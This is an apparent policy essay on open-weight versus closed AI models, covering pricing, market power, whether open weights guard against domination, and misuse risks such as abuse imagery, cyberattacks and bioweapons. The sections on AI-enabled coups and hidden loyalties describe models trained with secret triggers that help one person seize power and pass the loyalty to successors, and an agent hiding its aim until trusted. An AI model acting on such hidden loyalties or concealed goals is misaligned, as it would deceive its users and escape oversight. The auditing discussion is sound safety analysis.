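Companies that sell closed models seldom cut the price of an existing one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked weekly prices on OpenRouter. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of cases and open models in 10.5%. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly the same price as the version it replaced. Competition may have pushed Anthropic to offer a better model for the same money, but improvements in technology could also explain this.

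If open weights limit the prices of closed models, they do so only loosely. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its reasoning model o1. OpenAI still charged $10 for o3 that spring. Many customers must highly value the closed model's extra quality or face high switching costs.

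Open models can also become more expensive. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list price for an open model. Users of downloadable DeepSeek models can look for a cheaper host, which OpenAI's customers could not do after a similar increase.

### What investors seem to expect

Bond prices offer indirect evidence of whether investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 major releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren tracked the interest rate on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

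Interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the changes cancelled out when the two groups were pooled. Because many of the 31-day windows overlap, Björkegren also used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release, allows for the general trend in rates, and adds up the daily effects. The difference between open and closed releases remained, and it did not depend on model quality. Chinese and non-Chinese open models had similar effects.

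One explanation for the rise in long-term rates around open releases is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI among more companies, which would then borrow to buy their own computers. But a rise can also mean that investors expect faster growth or see a greater chance of catastrophe, and the release dates might have coincided with other news. In some tests, the rise around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the difference between the two groups was more robust. Björkegren found signs that shares in American AI companies did worse around open releases. That would be more direct evidence about competition, but the results were too noisy to rely on.

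*AI Premium* found that companies whose share prices rise and fall with the use of closed models earned higher stock returns, and found no such premium for the use of open-weight models. This fits a market in which closed models account for most of the money, but it does not show that companies gained nothing from using open models.

### The same chips, clouds and customers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have argued that openness leaves power over AI largely where it was. Most organisations cannot afford the computers needed to train a large model or run one for many users, so they depend on a few suppliers even when a model is released with all its data and code. In a 2023 paper, they also observe that technology companies first fought open-source software and later embraced it because it let them set technical standards while "benefiting from the free labor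 of open source contributors." NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes the paper on this point in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report.

Microsoft's behaviour supports this view. In July 2023 it began offering Meta's Llama 2 on its cloud, although it had invested heavily in OpenAI. According to NTIA, when a reporter asked why Microsoft would help a competitor, a spokesperson said that a choice of models would help extend its position as the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". Microsoft can still earn money from the computing when a customer chooses Llama 2 over OpenAI's model.

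NTIA judged that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on who builds the most advanced models, because of the cost of computing and other resources. It noted that Meta planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. It did expect open weights to increase competition among businesses that build products on top of the models. It also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is if a few companies still control most of the computers and skilled staff.

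The first prediction has held up reasonably well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still lead. The companies that have come closest to them, such as Moonshot, had their own money, researchers and computing, although they also learned from other developers' releases. The second prediction has come true in some cases. For example, Cursor built its coding agent on Moonshot's weights.

Some investors also distinguish between a model and the rest of a company's business. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, finds that competitive pressure falls mainly on the model. Companies that also have a cloud business, their own data or a close relationship with customers are less exposed. A lab that earns most of its money by selling access to a model could lose profits before it builds such advantages. If this is right, open weights may weaken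 OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving Google, Amazon and Microsoft in a stronger position.

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models add a second bottleneck on top of computing. In 2025, GPT-5 customers depended on data centres owned by a few large companies, and could get the model only from OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. DeepSeek V3 was available from 16 hosts, according to Nagle and Yue. These hosts still relied on chips from the same few makers, but they competed on price and speed. Cloud partners that sell the same closed model often charge identical prices, as Anthropic's partners did for Claude Sonnet 4.

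People can also avoid the cloud by running a small model on their own machine. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's headline index, while the best that fits on one server scores only 10 points below. The server option is a real alternative for organisations that can buy a server and do not need the strongest model.

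### Who hosts open models

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models for OpenRouter's customers in November 2024 and 90 a year later. Most of the 90 were newcomers that serve open models. But competition between hosts is uneven. In late 2025, at least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open models, while 137 others had only one host each. A customer that builds a product on one of those 137 can legally take the weights elsewhere, but would have to find another company willing to run them or set up the hardware itself.

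The number of hosts does not show how customers are divided among them, and good figures on this are scarce. The available evidence suggests that a few specialists have pulled ahead. Together AI and Fireworks had each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026, according to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital. That is large for companies that mainly run other people's models, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached $30 billion by the end of March.

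Amazon, Google and Microsoft host open models too, so a specialist host that rents chips from one of them is paying a competitor. When NTIA examined the question, no law required the large cloud companies to host open models, and the American Civil Liberties Union warned the agency that these companies could make competitors' models harder or more expensive to use.

OpenRouter, a major marketplace for open models, may also become less independent. It lets customers switch easily between models and hosts, which is part of why competition among hosts works. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Stripe does not sell a leading model, so it has no obvious reason to favour one developer. But the purchase would put one company in charge of both the marketplace and a large payments network.

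## Whether spreading capability guards against domination

Some defenders of open weights worry about an outcome worse than market dominance, in which a company, a government or a small group has AI so much better than everyone else's that courts, voters and rivals can no longer restrain it. They hope that people with capable AI of their own could prevent this.

### How AI could weaken the usual checks

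Anyone who wants to seize a country needs help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can stall or talk to the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove much of this protection.

They describe several ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow only the leader's orders. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally until it ran something important, such as a military network, and then help that person take power. If it also helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people in a lab or a government could have exclusive use of AI that far surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

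Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and people still do most of a government's work in 2026. The danger depends on AI that can replace most of them, and on institutions that adopt it faster than they learn to supervise it. Open weights mainly address the risk that a small group has exclusive access to capable AI. Being able to download a good model would not help citizens much if one person controlled an army of machines.

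### The argument for openness

Advocates of open weights rarely write out their whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. An actor whose AI is far better than everyone else's could overpower or evade the people who normally restrain it.
2. Rivals and citizens with comparable AI could resist.
3. Open weights give them comparable AI, and no owner can take it away.
4. People who have the weights can check that a model isn't secretly working for someone else.
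5. So releasing weights makes domination less likely.

Mark Zuckerberg has argued the second point. In 2024 he wrote that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as Fortune reported. His August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, applies the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but he expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems. He thinks the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train powerful models and keep them for itself. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says he is "more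 worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others raise.

Others care more about who gets to make decisions about AI. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert says one reason people want open models is that they question how anyone can trust one group to govern AI safely, although his own reasons are mostly scientific. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) warns that a lab that controls access to the best AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. He accepts that many of the people running these labs are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system".

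*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein's 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, starts from a government that already has too much power. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves her questions on a company's servers. The government can demand them from the company, and spies or rogue employees can steal them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, the questions never leave it. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela, use AI assistants. He has seen activists build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples are good evidence that AI helps small, poor organisations do more, but much weaker evidence that it restrains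 the governments they oppose.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi points out that some of the best-known advocates of open models, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, have money at stake. But he also thinks that having many models could reduce the concentration of power. Whether that argument holds depends on its premises.

### A check that arrives months late

On average, open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on broad measures and by longer on private tests. This lag hardly matters for much of a watchdog's work. For example, a journalist can search leaked documents with last year's model. But in a direct contest, such as an attack on a computer network, the older model may miss flaws that the newer one finds.

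Whether a late check still works depends on how long it takes to turn an advantage in AI into lasting control. Outsiders get a comparable model after the lag, L, plus the time a lab holds its own model back, h, and they need some further time, a, to put it to use. The check can work only if seizing control takes longer than

L + h + a

A four-month lag, the nearly four months that OpenAI held back o3, and an assumed three months to adopt the new model add up to about 11 months. Filling an army with obedient AI systems would probably take longer, so people with slightly older models might have time to notice and object. But a group with exclusive use of a much better hacking model might need only weeks.

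Zuckerberg's own comments on competition with China suggest that such delays matter. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that slowing American releases by a month could add significant risk. It is hard to hold that view and also think that citizens are safe with four-month-old models. Lambert suggests in *What comes next with open models* that if open models did overtake closed ones, the industry's profits would collapse, but the balance of power might be more stable in the long run.

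A lag would matter even more if AI began to improve itself. Suppose a lab has a share f of the world's compute and its AI finds ways to get m times as much intelligence from each chip. The lab then outweighs everyone else combined if

f × m > 1 − f, or f > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

Zuckerberg raises this possibility himself and suggests m could be 100 or more. At m = 100, a lab would need only 1% of the world's compute, and each of the five largest labs already has several times that. He hopes several labs will reach this stage around the same time, and he wants labs and cloud companies to keep most of their compute working for individual people. Either might help, but both could happen without anyone releasing weights.

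### What the side with more chips can do

When two sides have the same weights, the side with more chips is stronger because it can run more copies and let each one work for longer. Zuckerberg relies on this to answer fears about criminals and terrorists, arguing that the police and the military will have more compute and so will get more out of the same models. But a coup might come from the police or the military, and the advantage that lets them contain terrorists would also let them contain the opposition.

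How large this advantage is depends on how much extra compute helps. Economists often model a contest between two sides like this:

p = c₁ʳ ÷ (c₁ʳ + c₂ʳ)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute the two sides use, and r measures how much extra compute helps. With 100 times as much compute, the first side wins 99% of the time if r is 1, 91% if r is 0.5, and 61% if r is 0.1. Zuckerberg's courtroom would be fair only if r were small. A small r is plausible for a simple legal case, where a lawyer soon runs out of useful things to say, but less plausible for hacking, where a longer search tends to find more flaws.

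The actual differences are far greater than 100 to 1. OpenAI could have run about 100,000 copies of a model like Inkling, which needs 16 H200 chips, on its December 2025 fleet, while a newspaper that bought 16 of those chips could run one. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) thinks the full long-term benefit of open models is still very far off because compute is so scarce. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the agents activists need. Activists can rent a larger open-weight model from a hosting company, but that again puts their questions on a company's servers.

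Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra compute. PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address a world in which everyone has access but some people have far more compute than others. An auction could easily lead to that world, because the richest bidders can buy the most.

### Access that nobody can withdraw

The best-supported claim is that no owner can take back released weights. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A decision in Washington could therefore cut off a business in Paris or Delhi that depended on them. The US government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Lambert discussed on a podcast whether this was good or bad for open models, along with other countries' demand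 for alternatives. Neither a government nor the developer can similarly cut off a company's access to a copy of Kimi K2 on its own server.

Getting a copy in the first place is less certain. A government can block a site like Hugging Face, though Gladstein writes that nobody can stop people from downloading a model from one. Gladstein also reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, which would mean that the main library of open models belongs to an American company that must comply with American sanctions. People who already have the files can still pass them on.

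### Citizens and authoritarian states

Governments can download the same weights as their opponents. Gladstein himself says that China is using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that open models help hostile states that could not design such models from scratch.

The effect probably differs from country to country. China gains little as a user of open-weight models, since its own companies make most of the best ones. Chinese dissidents may gain more, although they would be relying on models from companies that the Chinese government can pressure. A poorer dictatorship without an AI industry has more to gain. It could use a downloaded model to sort through intercepted messages, and no foreign supplier could notice and cancel the contract. Unlike its opponents, it would also have cameras, official records and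 a police force to use with the model.

Because nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released, dissidents and secret police can both keep using them. There is little evidence on which group benefits more.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

People can run a model in complete privacy without knowing whether it serves someone else. To expose a secret loyalty by testing the model's answers, they would have to hit on whatever triggers it. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

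50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possible sequences. A loyalty might instead respond to a situation, such as an order to send in troops, which testers could at least try to simulate.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal calculations, and the training data may show where a loyalty came from. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model, and it failed. This suggests that greater access helps a lot, but it does not show what the teams could have done with the weights alone, which is all that outsiders have for most open-weight models. Only fully open models such as Olmo also provide the training data, and they are weaker.

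The most dangerous loyalties would be in models that armies, ministries and AI labs use, and the public may not be able to download those models. Open-weight models help only indirectly, by letting researchers develop and practise detection methods on them.

### Bostrom's warning about closer competition

The debate over whether openness prevents domination or makes AI more dangerous began soon after OpenAI was founded, originally with a promise to share its work. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that even people who worked on AI safety disagreed about this.

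In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom divides the question into the control problem, which is making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research promptly, but much of his analysis also applies to model weights.

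Bostrom reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data. More developers then stay close to the front, and it becomes less likely that one of them will monopolise the benefits. But the leader also finds it harder to take precautions without losing its lead. Suppose it needs six months to make a finished system safe, and its nearest rival is four months behind. If it pauses to do this work, the rival catches up two months before the work is finished. The leader faces a similar problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

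A larger field also makes it more likely to include someone reckless. If each of n developers would go ahead without adequate safeguards with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, this is 27% for three developers and 65% for ten.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness, because developers can easily fool themselves about whether their own systems are safe, and outsiders who can examine them may be more objective. He therefore favours openness about safety methods, goals and governance, and expects most openness to do more good than harm in the near term. But for advanced AI, he tentatively concludes that openness about code and science would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He also points out that a developer could be open early on and become secretive later, so early openness doesn't guarantee that it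 will share the eventual benefits. Meta, for example, released Llama's weights for years but kept Muse Spark closed.

He was unsure whether openness would weaken those who already hold power. If computing is the bottleneck, shared algorithms favour whoever can buy the most chips. But a small group could overtake everyone if only one idea is missing and they combine it with what is already public. So far, computing looks more like the bottleneck, which weakens the hope that open weights will redistribute power.

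Open weights probably matter less to today's race than Bostrom's analysis implies, because the leading closed labs are so close to one another in capability. A lab that paused for six months would lose its lead to another closed lab before any open-weight model caught up. Open weights would become a bigger obstacle if those labs agreed to slow down together. The agreement would have to include every company that might publish a comparable model, and it could not undo earlier releases.

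### Can many AIs keep one another in check?

Zuckerberg also applies the balance-of-power argument to AI systems themselves. He argues that if billions of people have agents with different goals, the agents will compete and check one another, and no single AI will be able to take over.

Bostrom had considered this idea nearly a decade earlier and found it doubtful. Many AIs might restrain one another without protecting people, just as competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that lived alongside them. AIs built from a common design could also share a flaw and fail together. Open weights may make this more likely, because developers adapt so many new models from one family, Qwen. Bostrom added that any balance among AIs might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

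Zuckerberg replies that people will not adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use agents, developers must have aligned the agents with their users. But people can trust a product for years before discovering that it harms them, and an agent with a hidden aim would have every reason to be useful until then.

### If attacking is easier than defending

A balance of power works only if the people in it can defend themselves or deter an attack. Bostrom imagines a time when anyone can cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural world, while protection against it remains far too expensive. Giving everyone else the same ability would not help. If enough people can make the microbe, somebody eventually will, through malice, blackmail or an accident. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the formula above gives a 63% chance that at least one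 does.

Zuckerberg reasonably argues that in computer security, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. He says Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent incident. He is less sure about biology, where he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and become more cautious if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small, but it is a poor plan if the first could be a pandemic, because vaccinating a population takes longer than the day a software company needs to send a fix to millions of computers.

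Other defenders of openness think that control by a few is a greater danger than misuse. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote that proprietary systems would soon control what everyone reads and watches, and that this was worse than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open models. It also quotes David Evan Harris, who agrees that no single entity should be the gatekeeper but thinks society can't yet contain the risks of AI without safeguards. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to pause advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A pause could reduce both dangers, but only if governments could enforce it on one another and on themselves.

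The disagreement is easier to resolve for particular abilities than for AI as a whole. Wide access to a model that fixes software or drafts legal arguments could strengthen citizens at little risk. Spreading an ability that mainly helps people cause irreversible harm does not protect anyone from domination, and it is better to ask who should oversee the few who have it.

### Sharing power without sharing weights

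Zuckerberg presents a choice between central control and wide distribution, much of it by Meta. Jeremy Daly calls this a false choice in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* and lists other options, including independent audits, legal liability and public research. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that Meta would be distributing access rather than power, because everyone's agent would run on the company's infrastructure and under its licences. He compares this to "home ownership in a company town" (Shimabukuro, 2026). People who download the weights can run them without Meta's infrastructure, but they are still bound by its licence and, like users of Meta's hosted agents, have no say in what the company trains next.

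Several other measures could do some of what open weights cannot.

| Measure | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared governance of a lab | A say in what the lab trains, releases and refuses to do | Owners may choose who takes part |
| Guaranteed access | The newest model for courts, legislators and journalists, without a lag | The lab or the government could still cut it off |
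| Independent audits | Inspection of closed models, their training data and how powerful customers use them | Auditors need full access and real independence |
| Competition law | Limits on mergers and on control of chips and cloud computing | Cases take years |
| A joint public laboratory | Frontier-scale computing under the control of several governments | It is expensive and could itself become too powerful |

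Meta has adopted a limited form of shared governance in which independent directors now approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This restrains Zuckerberg's discretion in ordinary cases, but he still controls the company. Bostrom suggests that competing labs could own shares in one another or run joint research projects. A lab that profits from its rival's success has less reason to cut corners to win. Competition authorities might object because these ties would also give the labs less reason to compete on price.

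Who gets guaranteed access matters a great deal. Zuckerberg wants labs to give the government copies of new models before training has finished, so that officials can protect critical systems. This could make the country safer from foreign hackers, but it would also give the executive branch the strongest AI before anyone else had it, which is close to the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Legislators, courts and independent auditors could receive the same models at the same time, which would preserve most of the security benefit. For ordinary users, Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people ask. If it works as described, it would give Gladstein's dissident much of the privacy of a local model without requiring a powerful computer, but she would still need Meta's permission to use it.

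*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical way to depend less on any one developer. Independent "judge" models would rate thousands of other models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable model. Small developers could then compete without building a model that is good at everything. However, whoever ran the main router would gain a good deal of power over which models people use. Most of the team works for Martian, which develops such routers.

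Audits are the most direct response to secret loyalties, because they can cover the systems that a lab or an army uses. Auditors would also need to examine who can give those systems orders, since an obedient model with no hidden aims could still help a president stage a coup.

A joint public laboratory would be the most far-reaching measure. With a large enough lead, it could develop AI more slowly and safely, which Bostrom thinks close competition rules out. It would need an enormous budget to match a frontier lab's spending on computing. It would also put the best AI in one place, so its founders would have to ensure that no single government or director could use the models without the others' consent.

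## The misuse risks of releasing weights

Released weights cannot be recalled, so criminals keep access to them, as do dissidents and small businesses. How much harm this causes depends on what a model lets people do that they could not do before.

### What a developer gives up

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix or withdraw the model the same day, and the change reaches every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only ask download sites to remove the files, and people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

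Developers of closed models can also monitor how people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how companies look for accounts linked to known attackers and run programs that recognise typical misuse, such as requests for malware. They can then close the accounts involved. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer has no account to close, and nobody else sees the prompts.

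People who have the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals, and Hugging Face carries thousands of copies altered in this way, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

A developer loses less control when people use its model through a hosting company, because the host can monitor requests and ban users. The risk of misuse therefore depends a good deal on what hardware the model needs. Many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone, so a lone offender can use one in private. Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, which a government or a rich criminal gang could buy. Most fraudsters would have to rent them from someone who might notice what they were doing.

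### Marginal risk, step by step

A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Their framework has six steps. They apply it to fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts should name the people who might cause harm, their resources and what they would do. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
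2. **Describe the existing risk.** People made such images with Photoshop for years. Before open image generators existed, users of a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit, Stop NCII, coordinates removal across several platforms. The software that makes them had already spread too widely to suppress.
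4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no technical skill can use it. Closed developers can at least try to block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues found several real cases with clear victims.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Nobody can stop the spread of general image models that run on a phone. Authorities and websites can still act against versions made specifically for abuse, and against the images themselves.
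6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Offenders may move to encrypted or anonymous services. Safer models in future would not help much either, because the old ones will still work.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here, but not in automated searches for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find such flaws long before language models existed, and in early 2024 the team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to do so.

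They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Taken alone, those six studies therefore had not shown that open models increased these harms, though the harms could still be large.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete test of whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of a release, and nobody can use it to assess unforeseen harms.

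### When each release becomes the baseline for the next

Bengio and colleagues raise a more serious problem. A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount, because each new model becomes one of the "existing models" that the next developer compares its own to.

Suppose that each release raises the yearly risk of some harm by 10% and that every developer considers 10% acceptable. If the risk starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

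Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

After 12 releases the risk is 3.1 times its original level, although no developer has exceeded its limit. Developers cannot bring the risk back down because they cannot withdraw the earlier models, but better defences could reduce it.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared the models with others already available and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues object that existing models are "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Developers have no common standard for deciding when a release is safe, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

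A developer can argue that someone else would soon have released a similar model anyway. That may be true of each developer, but the total risk still rises as they all release models. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for one company deciding about one model, but a poor one for a government making rules that cover all of them. A government could instead compare every release with the situation on a fixed date. But by the twelfth release, most of the risk added since that date would come from the eleven models already in circulation, and blocking the twelfth would not remove them.

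### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence of harm from open models is strongest for sexual images of children. The main source is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts are legally allowed to view such material to get it taken down.

In 2025 the analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). They placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw. Pandey (2026) reports newer figures for still images in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The last row of the table comes from CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) and covers a service that lets British children request the removal of sexual images of themselves.

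| Material | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) |
| AI-generated still images | 4,512 (all of 2025) | 6,310 (first half of 2026) |
| Children's reports of images they believed to be fake | 397 (all of 2025) | 420 (first half of 2026) |

These figures cover only what people found and reported, and the true totals are certainly higher. They also depend on where the analysts search, as the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns, so the number of videos online may not have grown 260-fold in a year. Some of the children may have been reporting ordinary photo editing. AI-generated material is still a small share of everything the IWF deals with.

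None of the counts separates open models from closed ones. The evidence about which tools offenders use comes instead from analysts who read their forums and found that open models are the "tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates them. Offenders warn one another that companies could trace them through cloud services, and some forums ban members who try to make abuse material with those services. On a single forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 models adapted for abuse, including some that imitate known victims. These victims are often adults now, and offenders can keep producing new abuse images of them years after the abuse ended.

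The IWF also links the jump in videos to the arrival of better open video models in 2025. Without such models some offenders would try closed ones, but they would run a much greater risk of arrest. Open image and video models have therefore very probably made this crime easier and more common, though nobody can say by how much.

### Cyberattacks

Few of the publicly known cases of hackers using AI involve an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug, which got some of its commands from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. But the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service, so Hugging Face could have cut it off. The following month the security company ESET found ransomware that used gpt-oss, but the ransomware turned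 out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

The best-known case of large-scale misuse involves a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the attacks because it could see the group's activity, and it then banned the accounts and warned the targets. If the group had run Kimi, an open-weight model, on its own servers, the public would probably never have learned which model it used. Bengio and colleagues note that investigators can rarely tell from an attack how much AI contributed to it. The shortage of known cases involving open models is therefore only weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

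Government tests give a better idea of what attackers could do. In tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even at 10%, someone who attacked 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one, if the outcomes were independent. Real networks may be harder targets, since their owners can spot a failed attempt and respond.

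K3's result also undermines part of the 2024 assessment. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, and that this balance would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable when open models could barely find a security flaw, but it needs to be rechecked now that one of them can sometimes carry out an entire attack. Open models probably add some risk from hackers who want to avoid monitoring, though the public record does not show how much damage this has caused so far.

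### Biological weapons

No public evidence shows that anyone has used an AI model to make a biological weapon. The concern comes from tests of what models know. In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also describe a trial in which models without the usual safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on tasks meant to resemble the work of acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, though most were small.

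*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, which takes more than knowing what to do. Between June and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core of the series, and four did so in the AI group (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

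The difference was not significant, but with so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the completion rate only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Mid-2025 models evidently did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but they may have helped a little.

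The result is harder to apply to late 2026. By early 2026, open-weight models matched some leading closed models of mid-2025, so the trial gives a rough idea of what beginners could do with the open models of that time. Newer models are more capable and can work through long tasks with less guidance. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. The trial also tested only beginners. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes trained people more efficient, and an experienced biologist with a better model might gain more.

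The concern extends beyond language models to the specialised models that scientists use to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave, most of which have open weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, a survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers have used one model to design a working virus, though it infects only bacteria. General-purpose AI agents can now operate some of these tools for people who would not know how to use them alone, but there has been little research on how much this helps them.

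Would-be attackers still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. The chance that an open model helps someone overcome all these obstacles is probably low now, but nobody has measured it well. The possible harm is so large that even a small increase in that chance matters. Weak evidence of an effect is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for phishing.

### The lag as time to prepare

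Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first. Defenders then have the months before an open-weight model catches up to prepare for a time when anybody can use that ability without supervision. If L is the lag and e is any extra time for which defenders can use the closed model before its public release, they have

W = L + e

months. Open-weight models trail by about four months on broad measures and six to seven in cybersecurity. Whether that is enough depends on the defence. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a fix every H months. The share still vulnerable at the end of the period is

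2^(−W ÷ H)

If W is 6.5 months and H is one month, as it might be for software that updates itself, about 1% of systems remain vulnerable. If H is six months, as it might be for hospital equipment or factory controls, 47% remain vulnerable. Giving defenders the closed model two months early would cut that to 37%.

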